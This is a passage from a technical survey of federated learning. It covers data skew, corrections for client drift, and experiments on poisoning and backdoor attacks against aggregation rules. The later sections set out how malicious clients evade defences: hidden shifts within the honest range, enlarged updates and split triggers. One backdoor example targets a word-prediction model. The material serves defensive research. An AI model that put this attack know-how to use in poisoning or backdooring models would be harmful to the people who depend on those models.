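| Li, Diao and colleagues | 70.4% | 68.2% (Dirichlet 0.5) | 10.0% (one class per client) |
| Jimenez and colleagues | 66.1% | 63.4% (distance of 0.5) | 43.2% (distance of 0.9) |

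The experiments by Zhao's group and by Li and Diao's group both used ten clients with one class each, but one model reached 44% accuracy and the other did no better than guessing. The networks, learning rates and lengths of training differed. Zhao's group trained for 500 rounds with one pass through the local data per round, while Li and Diao's group trained for 50 rounds with ten passes per round. An accuracy loss reported for "non-IID data" is therefore hard to interpret without the training set-up.

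Hsu and colleagues showed how much a change on the server alone can recover. They gave 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images each and added *momentum*. The server keeps a running total $v$ of past updates and applies

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + \Delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

where $\Delta$ is the average update of the current round and $\beta$, below 1, makes older updates fade. If only five clients report in a round and each holds one or two classes, the average pulls towards a few classes at a time. Momentum combines the pulls of many rounds. In the most skewed setting it raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9%, not far below the 86.0% of training on pooled data. The best learning rate became harder to find, however, especially with few clients per round.

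Other kinds of skew did much less harm in these benchmarks. In Li and Diao's tests on CIFAR-10, noise on the inputs lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 70.4% to 68.9%, while unequal amounts of data (quantity skew) raised it slightly, to 72.0%. Quantity skew also helped in one of Jimenez's tests, raising accuracy on medical records in the Physionet collection from 58.2% to 64.2%. A likely reason is that a client with much of the data trains almost as if the data were pooled.

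### Two corrections for drift

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced *FedProx*, which adds a penalty to each client's loss for moving away from the global model $w_t$. The client minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

In the example with minima at 0 and 10, clients that fully minimise this penalised loss settle at 6.4 for $\gamma = 1$, 8.3 for $\gamma = 9$ and 8.9 for $\gamma = 100$. A stronger penalty brings them closer to 9 but slows training. Each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to the final value with $\gamma = 9$, but only about 5% with $\gamma = 100$.

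SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step instead. Every client keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates, and the client's step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla F_k(w) - c_k + c)$$

At $w = 9$ the two clients' gradients are 9 and −9. With accurate estimates, $c_1 = 9$, $c_2 = -9$ and $c = 0$, so both corrected gradients are zero and neither client changes the model. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as the one that makes every client's gradient zero at the joint optimum. In a simplified version, the clients compute fresh estimates at the start of each round and take five local steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The model starts at 5 and reaches 10.2, 8.6, 9.1 and 9.0 over four rounds. FedAvg with the same settings stops at 7.1.

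Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on handwritten characters, with 20 of 100 clients taking part in each round. They either sorted the data by label, so that clients had very different classes, or mixed 10% of each client's data at random before sorting the rest. The table shows how many rounds a simple linear classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy.

| Local passes per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, 10% mixed | SCAFFOLD, 10% mixed |
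|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | Over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

On fully sorted data, extra local training made FedAvg slower, as the theory of drift predicts. With only 10% of the data mixed, extra local training helped both FedAvg and SCAFFOLD, and SCAFFOLD's lead shrank. For a small neural network on sorted data, SCAFFOLD's final accuracy was modestly higher than FedAvg's, at 80.1% against 78.7%. FedProx needed more than 1,000 rounds on the sorted data at every setting, but its penalty was fixed at $\gamma = 1$ and tuning might have helped.

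FedProx's best-known result, an average gain of 22 percentage points over FedAvg, comes from tests in which 90% of the selected devices were too slow to finish their work. FedAvg discarded these devices' updates, while FedProx used their partial work, so the gain does not measure the effect of the penalty alone. Li, Sahu and colleagues also found that, even without slow devices, the penalty made training on skewed data more stable, though it could slow training on evenly distributed data.

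In the benchmark by Li, Diao and colleagues, the corrections made little difference on CIFAR-10:

| Split | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70.4% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| Label skew (Dirichlet 0.5) | 68.2% | 67.9% | 69.8% |
| Noise on the inputs | 68.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Label skew and noise | 66.1% | 64.8% | 67.8% |

SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg by 1.6 points under label skew, but also by 1.1 points without any skew. With one class per client, it did not improve at all during training. Under quantity skew on a two-class version of Covtype, it averaged only 63.2%, against 88.1% for FedAvg, and its results varied widely between runs. SCAFFOLD also doubles the communication and requires clients to store their estimates between rounds, so it suits hospitals better than phones that may take part only once. No method in the benchmark won in every setting. The 2025 results look similar.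 Under the most severe label skew on CIFAR-10, FedProx reached 44.3% and FedAvg 43.2%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

### Fine-tuning language models

Many recent experiments adapt a trained language model to a task. To reduce communication, clients often use *LoRA*, which trains two small matrices $A$ and $B$ and adds their product $BA$ to the original weights, which stay fixed. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately introduces an error. If one client has $A = B = 1$ and another has $A = B = 3$, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but the averaged matrices are 2 and 2, with a product of 4. There would be no error if all clients had the same $A$ and $B$, so skewed data can increase the error by making their matrices differ more.

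*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) compared several methods on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, using both even and skewed data splits. In two of the tasks, MNLI and the much smaller RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | MNLI, even | MNLI, skewed | RTE, even | RTE, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg on all weights | 82.5% | 81.1% | 75.1% | 68.2% |
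| FedIT (averages the LoRA matrices) | 75.6% | 69.8% | 66.5% | 58.9% |

On MNLI, training all the weights nearly removed the effect of skew, but on RTE every method lost between 5.8 and 9.5 points, including those designed for skewed data. Starting from a trained model therefore does not always protect against skew. Jimenez and colleagues also found this with images. Two pretrained networks did worse than a small network trained from scratch once label skew became extreme, which they attribute to clients updating only the last layers.

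The tests have changed less than the models. *FedLoVA* (November 2026) fine-tunes a model with 355 million parameters on GLUE tasks, divided among three clients by a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, although it also tests clients with different languages or ways of writing. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tests stronger skew, with a parameter as low as 0.01. This kind of label skew suits tasks with a few fixed answers but is hard to define for open-ended writing.

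### Faulty clients

The labels were correct in all the label-skew experiments. Faults such as broken sensors, wrong labels and preprocessing errors make the data incorrect, and the effect on the average depends on the fault.

The noise tests by Jimenez and colleagues come closest to simulating broken sensors. They added random noise to every client's inputs, with a variance 30 times as large at the last client as at the first. The table gives accuracy without noise and at the strongest noise level.

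| Dataset | Pooled, no noise | FedAvg, no noise | Pooled, noisy | FedAvg, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 70.5% | 66.1% | 69.7% | 65.8% |
| Physionet (heart data) | 63.7% | 58.0% | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| Covtype (forest data) | 95.6% | 95.0% | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Bad inputs can thus do as much harm as severe label skew, but federation isn't always the cause. Pooling the noisy data would not have helped on Physionet, but on Covtype FedAvg lost about 18 points more than pooled training did. Every client was noisy to some degree, so the test resembles a federation of ageing sensors more than one broken sensor among many good ones.

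Wrong labels have a more predictable effect. Suppose ten hospitals have the same number of scans of a certain kind, all showing pneumonia, and one hospital has swapped its labels. If the model gives these scans a probability $p$ of pneumonia, each of the nine correct hospitals pulls $p$ upwards with a strength proportional to $1-p$, and the tenth pulls it downwards in proportion to $p$. The pulls balance when

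$$9(1-p) = p$$

which gives $p = 0.9$. The model is less confident than it should be but still makes the right diagnosis. If only the faulty hospital has scans of this kind, nothing balances its pull, and the model learns the wrong diagnosis. Skew therefore makes an ordinary labelling error more dangerous.

Some attack experiments also serve as tests of such faults. For example, a faulty script could relabel digits in the same way as the poisoned client in Peng and colleagues' tests.

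A preprocessing error can have a much larger effect than swapped labels. If one hospital records patients' weight in grams and the others use kilograms, its weight values are 1,000 times too large. In logistic regression the gradient is the prediction error times the input, so this hospital's gradient for that feature can be about 1,000 times too large. Even after averaging divides it by ten, it outweighs the other hospitals' gradients combined. A range check on the input or a limit on the update's length would stop this error, but neither would detect swapped labels.

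Independent faults also partly cancel when updates are averaged, unlike coordinated attacks. If ten clients have independent random errors of size 1, the error in their average is typically about 0.3, whereas ten attackers who all push in the same direction by 1 move the average by 1. An attacker can also choose its update to fit the current model and stay just inside a limit, while a faulty script repeats the same mistake every round without adjusting it to avoid detection. An honest hospital would probably correct its mistake if told about it, but with secure aggregation the server cannot tell which hospital to contact.

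### Natural skew

Li, Diao and colleagues used artificial splits because these let them control the skew exactly and because real federated datasets are hard to obtain. They acknowledge that such splits may not reflect real distributions. When they treated ten users in an online advertising dataset as clients, the users differed in both how often they clicked and how much data they had. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) found that studies nevertheless concentrate on label skew and that the field has no agreed set of test scenarios.

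Splitting a benchmark among clients also makes the problem easier because every CIFAR-10 photograph keeps its single, agreed label, however the experimenter distributes the photographs. Clients therefore never contradict one another as hospitals with different diagnostic thresholds do. The usual test set also has the same mix of classes as the whole collection, so average accuracy can hide poor results at one client. If a classifier is right for 90% of patients at nine hospitals and 60% at a tenth, a children's hospital, its average over ten equal test sets is still 87%.

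Datasets with natural divisions avoid some of these problems, but only if the clients follow those divisions. Li, Diao and colleagues used handwritten digits from known writers and reached 99.4% accuracy with FedAvg. But they assigned the writers to ten clients at random, so each client held many people's handwriting and most of the natural differences averaged out. Li, Sahu and colleagues kept such differences. They treated each of 772 Twitter accounts as a client for judging the mood of tweets, and each of 143 speaking roles in Shakespeare as a client for predicting the next character. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) extended tests on CIFAR to iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

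*FLamby* (2022) is the closest match for hospitals. It is a collection of seven healthcare datasets with natural splits, meaning that no experimenter designed the differences between clients, and it is meant for federations of 2 to 50 reliable clients. It includes baseline results for standard federated methods, so a hospital group can compare a new method with FedAvg on these datasets.

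## Experiments on attacks that degrade the whole model

In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker wants the lowest possible accuracy. Researchers study these attacks by adding attackers to the same kind of simulation that they use for skewed data. They make a fixed share of the simulated clients malicious, choose one attack and one aggregation rule, train the model, and compare its final test accuracy with that of a run without attackers. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, puts the usual number of clients at 20 to 100.

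### From crude attacks to hidden ones

The simplest untargeted attacks are sign flipping, in which a client reverses the sign of its honest update, and the Gaussian attack, in which it sends large random noise. A broken device could do either by accident. To withstand such clients, Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017, and Yin and colleagues proposed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean in 2018. These rules work well when bad updates lie far from the honest ones.

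Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that harmful updates need not be far from honest ones. Their attackers all shift many parameters slightly in the same direction, staying within the range of honest updates. With 20% of the clients corrupt, this cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%. The attackers didn't have to see anyone else's updates, because the data were evenly mixed across clients and they could estimate from their own data how much honest updates vary.

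The seven-client example shows why robust rules fail to block this. Five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, which average 4. The other two are attackers, and the table compares the case where they send 40 and 50 with the case where they both send 1.

| Rule | Attackers send 40 and 50 | Attackers both send 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.7 | 2 |
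| Krum | 3 | 1 |

When the attackers hide at the edge of the honest range, the plain mean comes closest to 4. The robust rules discard the honest 9, or give it little influence, and keep the attackers' values. Attackers hiding this way can move the result further when honest clients disagree more. If the honest updates were ten times closer to their average, the attackers could move the result only a tenth as far.

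The same reversal occurs in training. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) split CIFAR-10 unevenly among ten clients, three of them malicious, and measured final accuracy under each attack. The hidden attack was a simplified version of Baruch and colleagues' attack, without coordination between attackers.

| Rule | Hidden attack | Sign flipping | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
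| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |

FedAvg did no better than guessing under Gaussian noise but beat all four robust rules under the hidden attack. Multi-Krum did well under the noise but poorly under the hidden attack, even though Al-Masri gave it the true number of attackers.

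Later attackers made more deliberate use of the spread among honest updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review and benchmark of the field, describes two examples. Fang and colleagues (2020) tailored the malicious update to a particular aggregation rule, for instance by looking for a harmful change that Krum would still select. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) needed no knowledge of the rule. Their Min-Max attack keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Skewed data push honest updates apart, which loosens this limit.

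### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

Most papers test a new defence against a few attacks their authors chose, which makes results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training methods and two levels of skew, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round. Clients either took one training step per round or, as in FedAvg, trained for longer before reporting. In the skewed version, clients held equal amounts of data, but their label proportions came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5.

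The defences included several that go beyond the classic rules:

- *Norm clipping* shortens every update above a fixed length and averages the results.
- *DnC* finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops the clients furthest out along it.
- *FLAME*, designed against backdoors, groups updates by direction, shortens those it accepts and adds noise.
- *FLTrust* compares each update with one that the server computes from a small dataset of its own.

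The table gives average accuracy over the eight model-poisoning attacks. Clients took one step per round except in the last column.

| Defence | MNIST, even | MNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, skewed | CIFAR-10, skewed, longer local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
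| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Geometric median | 66.2% | 45.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% | 75.4% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% | 68.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

On evenly split data, FLTrust, DnC, FLAME and the coordinate-wise median resisted the attacks well. On skewed CIFAR-10 data with one training step per round, FLTrust stayed first, but DnC fell from second to seventh, FLAME fell from third to eighth, and plain norm clipping rose to second. With longer local training, DnC came first, so a ranking from one training method may not apply to another.

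Averaged over both training methods and both levels of skew, the classic rules Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median scored between 57% and 60% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, below even the 62.4% of the undefended mean. Bucketing combined with Krum came last on both datasets, at 38.5% on MNIST and 41.1% on CIFAR-10, although in theory bucketing should help with skewed data if attackers are few.

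The Min-Max attack shows most clearly how much skewed data helps an attacker. On MNIST with one step per round, skew lowered average accuracy across the defences from 96.9% to 93.7% without an attack, and from 87.2% to 27.6% under Min-Max.

Crude attacks still did harm. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise reduced average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, slightly more than the attack by Fang and colleagues, because several defences have no protection against very large updates. The hidden attack of Baruch and colleagues reduced it only to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the standard formula for calculating the size of the shift, which gave too small a value here. Malkani found that, with one attacker among four or six clients, the formula gives a shift of zero. The attacker then sends the exact average, so passing such a test is little evidence that a defence works.

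The number of attackers also matters. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 5 to 24 out of 50 clients on MNIST, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Critics of this research consider 24 attackers out of 50 an unrealistic share.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, also found that each defence they examined had its own weak point. They proposed letting the server choose between several defences as training proceeds. They then designed a new attack with 5% to 15% more impact than earlier ones.

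### Poisoned data against forged updates

The other seven attacks in the benchmark poison the training data, and some also manipulate the update. They left overall accuracy largely intact. Under label flipping, for example, average accuracy was 70.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.2% without an attack, and 91.5% on MNIST, compared with 95.1%.

This does not prove that poisoned data are harmless to the whole model, because all seven data-poisoning attacks were targeted, meaning that they aimed at particular wrong answers, whereas the model-poisoning attacks aimed at low accuracy. The two groups therefore differed in goal as well as method. On CIFAR-10, label flipping rarely achieved even its own goal, with an average attack success rate of 9.1%, while backdoor attacks succeeded far more often.

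A defence that works against model poisoning may fail against data poisoning, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, Krum, which did poorly against model poisoning, held the average success rate of the data-poisoning attacks to 9.0%, compared with 57.9% for the mean. With FLTrust, the strongest defence against model poisoning, the average was 46.3%.

Zhang and colleagues found that skew helped almost all the model-poisoning attacks, but they found no clear trend for data poisoning. Longer local training weakened most model-poisoning attacks and strengthened most data-poisoning ones, which had more steps per round to build up the intended error.

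### A trusted dataset on the server

FLTrust does well against forged updates because its server has evidence that other servers lack. The server keeps a small clean dataset and uses it to compute its own update $g_0$ in every round. It then gives client $i$, which sent $g_i$, the trust score

$$S_i = \max\left(0, \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, so the score is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles or further apart. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$, then averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

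Suppose $g_0 = (1, 0)$. Two honest clients send (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an attacker sends (−50, 0). The scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the average is (0.85, 0.30). The attacker's update has no effect, and neither would the same update from ten more attackers. FLTrust does not rely on an honest majority. The theoretical limits for skewed data assume a server without outside evidence, so they do not apply to FLTrust in their usual form.

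The server has to obtain this dataset, and the data must resemble the clients'. Zhang and colleagues gave their server data from the same distribution as the clients', which is the most favourable case. If the ten hospitals' server had only adult chest X-rays, the children's hospital might send an update at right angles to $g_0$. FLTrust would then give it no weight, however accurate the hospital's records were. Whoever selects the trusted data thus also decides which patients the server treats as normal. Some federations have no such data. Al-Masri rules out a trusted dataset for networks of sensors and household devices.

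### Newer rules for skewed data

Al-Masri's own rule, FedTether, is meant to avoid penalising honest clients by intervening only when an update is clearly abnormal. The server measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and compares it with the typical distance in that round. Updates within a generous margin keep their full weight, and the weight falls off quickly beyond it. If no update crosses the margin, the result is identical to that of FedAvg.

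In the test with ten clients, FedTether reached 68.5% under the hidden attack, 60.0% under sign flipping and 72.4% under Gaussian noise. It matched or nearly matched the best older rule in all three cases. With four attackers using the hidden attack, it reached 56.6%, against 31.8% for the median and 14.8% for Multi-Krum. But none of these attackers adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew the margin could stay inside it, and Al-Masri leaves defending against attackers who cooperate to shift the median to future work.

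*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in centred clipping, which shortens distant updates but still counts them. Attackers whose updates all deviate in the same direction therefore shift the result that way in every round. The paper's rule, TQ, ignores updates beyond a certain radius and averages the rest.

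Part of MNIST was sorted by label before being divided among 20 clients, so a larger sorted share meant more skew. For each rule, the table gives the average accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Rule | 6 attackers, 50% sorted | 6 attackers, 60% sorted | 6 attackers, 70% sorted | 7 attackers, 50% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 33.6% | 10.3% | 31.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% | 57.8% |
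| Krum | 50.3% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 65.0% |
| TQ | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 91.5% |

Some of the older rules' results varied widely between runs, but the median clearly did worse when more of the data was sorted. With the same number of attackers, it produced a usable model when 50% of the data was sorted and one that was only guessing at 70%. TQ scored lowest against the hidden attack in all four settings, which makes sense because it discards distant updates and gives no protection against nearby ones. None of the six attacks was designed to defeat TQ.

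Label flipping, one of the six attacks, did little damage. With seven attackers and 50% of the data sorted, accuracy stayed at or above 86.9% with every aggregation rule, while some forged updates reduced accuracy to about 10% with the geometric median and centred clipping. This fits the theory that changed labels can produce only updates of limited size.

Wang and colleagues also tested two repairs for the older rules, nearest-neighbour mixing and bucketing, against forged updates that reversed the honest direction. Mixing kept accuracy high with nine attackers out of 20 when half the data was sorted, but the rules still failed when more than 80% was sorted. Bucketing failed with more than four attackers. Methods for correcting client drift might also reduce the spread of honest updates, but researchers have often tested them without attackers. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in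 Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends testing them under poisoning too.

### The price when nobody attacks

A server does not know in advance whether anyone will attack, so it must always run its defence, and some loss is unavoidable even without an attack. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proved that a defence configured to withstand two attackers among ten clients has a robustness coefficient of at least 0.25 even if all ten are honest.

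Malkani measured the loss on three of FLamby's healthcare datasets, which cover heart disease (four hospitals), breast cancer survival (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres). The models were linear, and all clients had equal weight. All clients were honest, but the server guarded against one attacker. The table gives accuracy for heart disease, the share of patient pairs ranked in the correct order of survival for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over lesion types for skin lesions.

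| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9% | 82.0% | 49.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8% | 79.2% | 44.3% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 79.7% | 44.2% |
| Krum | Needs at least five clients | 69.0% | 23.2% |
| Multi-Krum | Needs at least five clients | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 81.9% | 49.4% |

Krum lost 13 points on breast cancer and more than half of its accuracy on skin lesions. Centred clipping lost almost no accuracy overall and improved it on heart disease. This makes centred clipping attractive for small groups of hospitals, although it collapsed under some attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests.

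The average does not show which hospitals lose out. The two medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping all reduced the influence of the hospitals whose updates lay furthest from the rest, regardless of their size. On heart disease this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients; the coordinate-wise median gave it about half of an equal share. On skin lesions it was the largest centre, with 53% of the images, whose influence also fell to about half of an equal share. The smallest centre gained influence there, and the geometric median raised accuracy on its patients from 76.6% to 91.3%.

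Weighting hospitals by their number of patients can make the results worse. Under a weighted median, the largest skin centre holds more than half of the weight, so the median is always its update and the other five centres contribute nothing. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under weighted FedAvg. When the largest centre was malicious, overall accuracy fell to about 12% under most attacks. Malkani advises selecting or trimming clients by count and applying the weights only afterwards.

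Filters that reject whole updates raise the same problem. *FUSE* (2026) examined the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss, which come from the clients that the current model serves worst. A length-based filter rejected between 22.2% and 35.7% of these honest updates and caught only 61.1% to 68.6% of malicious updates. The paper's own filter rejected at most 9.7% of the same honest updates and caught at least 85.7% of malicious ones, so better filters can avoid some of the harm to unusual clients.

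A hidden attack can add to the harm without changing average performance much. On heart disease data, Malkani placed a malicious update one standard deviation from the average of the honest updates. This attack was the mildest overall and barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under FedAvg, but that hospital lost 9.5 points under the coordinate-wise median.

In small federations, the usual comparison with a clean run can also overstate the damage done by malicious updates, because a hospital that turns malicious stops contributing honest data. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating each run without the attacking hospital. When Cleveland, which held 41% of the heart patients, attacked a federation that used the median, accuracy fell by 18.8 points. Leaving Cleveland out lowered accuracy by 19.1 points, so the malicious updates themselves did no measurable damage. Under FedAvg,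 leaving Cleveland out lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, and its attack lowered it by a further 7.2.

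## Experiments on backdoors planted by manipulated clients

A test set that reveals an attack on the whole model will usually miss a backdoor, because a backdoor changes the model's answers to very few inputs. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds. They found 30 green cars among CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs. If a test set contained green cars at the same rate, a model that got every one of them wrong would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, less than the usual variation between training runs. A backdoor is even harder to notice in a keyboard model. The paper's word predictor was right at most about 20% of the time without any attack, so one more odd suggestion would not stand out.

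Measuring the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger. Experimenters have them because they chose the trigger, but the operator of a real server does not know which inputs to try.

### One attacker in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran the founding experiment on two tasks. For CIFAR-10, they simulated 100 clients with moderately skewed data and selected ten at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were photographed in front of a striped wall. For word prediction, 83,293 Reddit users served as clients, 100 per round, and the attacker wanted the model to end a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name.

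An attacker that only poisoned its data achieved little, because averaging diluted its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore let the attacker enlarge its update to offset the dilution, which works because one client can force an average to any value. When a single attacker was selected in a single round, success on the backdoor jumped to almost 100% and ordinary accuracy did not change, while data poisoning failed completely in the same test.

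An attacker with several clients gets selected more often. The table shows how many it needed for similar average success over 100 rounds.

| Task | Enlarged updates | Poisoned data only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, high success | 1% of clients | 20% of clients |
| Word prediction, 50% success | 0.01% of clients (8) | 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) |

The paper's introduction puts the last number at 400 instead of about 2,000. With either number, the attacker needed at least 50 times as many clients when it could only poison data. For backdoors, this supports the conjecture by Avent and colleagues that model poisoning is the stronger method. It also suggests that a proof of training, as in Helen, would help here, because an attacker who could no longer enlarge its update would have to recruit many more clients.

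Honest clients gradually train a backdoor away, at a speed that depends on their data. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the one for green cars, probably because green cars look more like the other cars in honest clients' data. In the word predictor, backdoors on common sentences faded sooner than those on unusual ones. Most of that model's parameters represent individual words, and a client updates only the parameters for words in its text, so those for a rare phrase can stay almost unchanged for a long time. Even a fairly weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds.

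Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes backdoor attacks easier, because it hides both the malicious update and its sender. They also doubt that inspecting individual updates would help. Federated learning is meant to use unusual data, so the server has to accept updates that differ widely. In their tests, an attacker who knew the detection method could also train an update that passed it, and the Krum aggregation rule made their attack more effective.

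The point about secure aggregation follows from its definition, but the claim that inspection would fail anyway is empirical. Whether it holds depends on the detector and on how much honest updates differ, and later researchers have disputed it.

### Limits on the size of an update

The obvious weakness of an enlarged update is its length. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) had the server shorten every update above a fixed length and add a little random noise to the result. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, treating each person as one client, and selected 30 clients per round. The backdoor was meant to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

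Even without a defence, the attack weakened as the share of malicious clients fell below 1%. It worked at 3.3%, which meant about one attacker per round.

If 30 clients have equal weight, a length limit of 3 lets one attacker move the average by at most 0.1, and a limit of 10 by at most 0.33. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates were shorter than 2, so a limit of 3 affected few honest clients. It stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 was too high by itself but worked better with noise. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit and always stayed just inside it, which makes the result more convincing. They also point out that a server could in principle use cryptographic range proofs to enforce such a limit on hidden updates.

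The result may not carry over fully to other tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced it on the digits, where a length limit with noise cut the backdoor's success rate from about 88% to 16%. But on Reddit comments, a length limit alone left three backdoors with success rates of about 60% to 70%, and on tweets, a length limit with noise left a success rate of 35%.

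Newer tests on images show the same pattern. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave an attacker control of four of 100 clients, limited the length of each update and added light noise. At the end of the attack, the backdoor worked on 0.4% of triggered inputs for MNIST digits, 66.2% for Fashion-MNIST clothing images and 71.5% for CIFAR-10. The attacker's clients had not enlarged their updates, so the length limit removed little. Such a limit therefore defeats the single oversized update of 2018, but a patient attacker with several clients can still succeed within it on harder tasks.

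Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues answered Sun's group more directly in *Attack of the Tails*. Their *edge-case* backdoors use inputs that look easy to classify but rarely occur in the training or test data. With careful tuning, they planted such backdoors in models for image classification, text recognition, word prediction and sentiment analysis. They also proved that, in general, a model robust to backdoors would have to be robust to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake. Nobody knows how to guarantee that robustness either. They also argued that finding a backdoor in a finished model can be computationally hard.

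Who holds examples of the trigger largely explains the disagreement. In Sun's experiment, honest clients could correct the model on the same 7s that the attacker wanted it to misread. In the experiment by Bagdasaryan's group, only the attacker had the chosen cars, and edge-case backdoors rely on inputs that hardly any client has. The mark in the corner of a chest X-ray is closer to an edge case than to Sun's 7s, because no honest hospital has correctly labelled scans with the mark. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also warn of serious consequences for fairness, which is plausible because rare inputs often come from small groups of people.

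### Several attackers with pieces of one trigger

An attacker who controls several clients can divide the trigger among them. If the mark on the X-ray consisted of four short lines, each of four corrupt hospitals could train on scans with just one line, and the attacker would later activate the backdoor with all four. This *distributed backdoor attack*, or DBA, dates from 2020. Its inventors reported that it was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by a single attacker using the whole trigger. Researchers have since used it as a standard test for new defences.

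Lian and colleagues show that the original comparison could not support this conclusion. It compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, to one attacker with the whole trigger. The four attackers together also sent more bad updates, trained on more poisoned examples and had more weight in the average. Any of these advantages could explain their success, even if dividing the trigger did not help.

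Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of distributed backdoors. None compared divided and complete triggers with the same attackers, and 12 never measured how long the backdoor lasted after the attackers stopped, although persistence was one of the claimed advantages. Lian and colleagues also audited 15 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2021 and 2025, that used DBA to test a defence or as a rival to a new attack. Four did not report how many clients ran the attack, and eight did not report whether these clients joined every round or only when the server selected them. None tested whether a single piece of the trigger still worked. They chose the 15 papers deliberately, so these counts do not give rates for the whole field.

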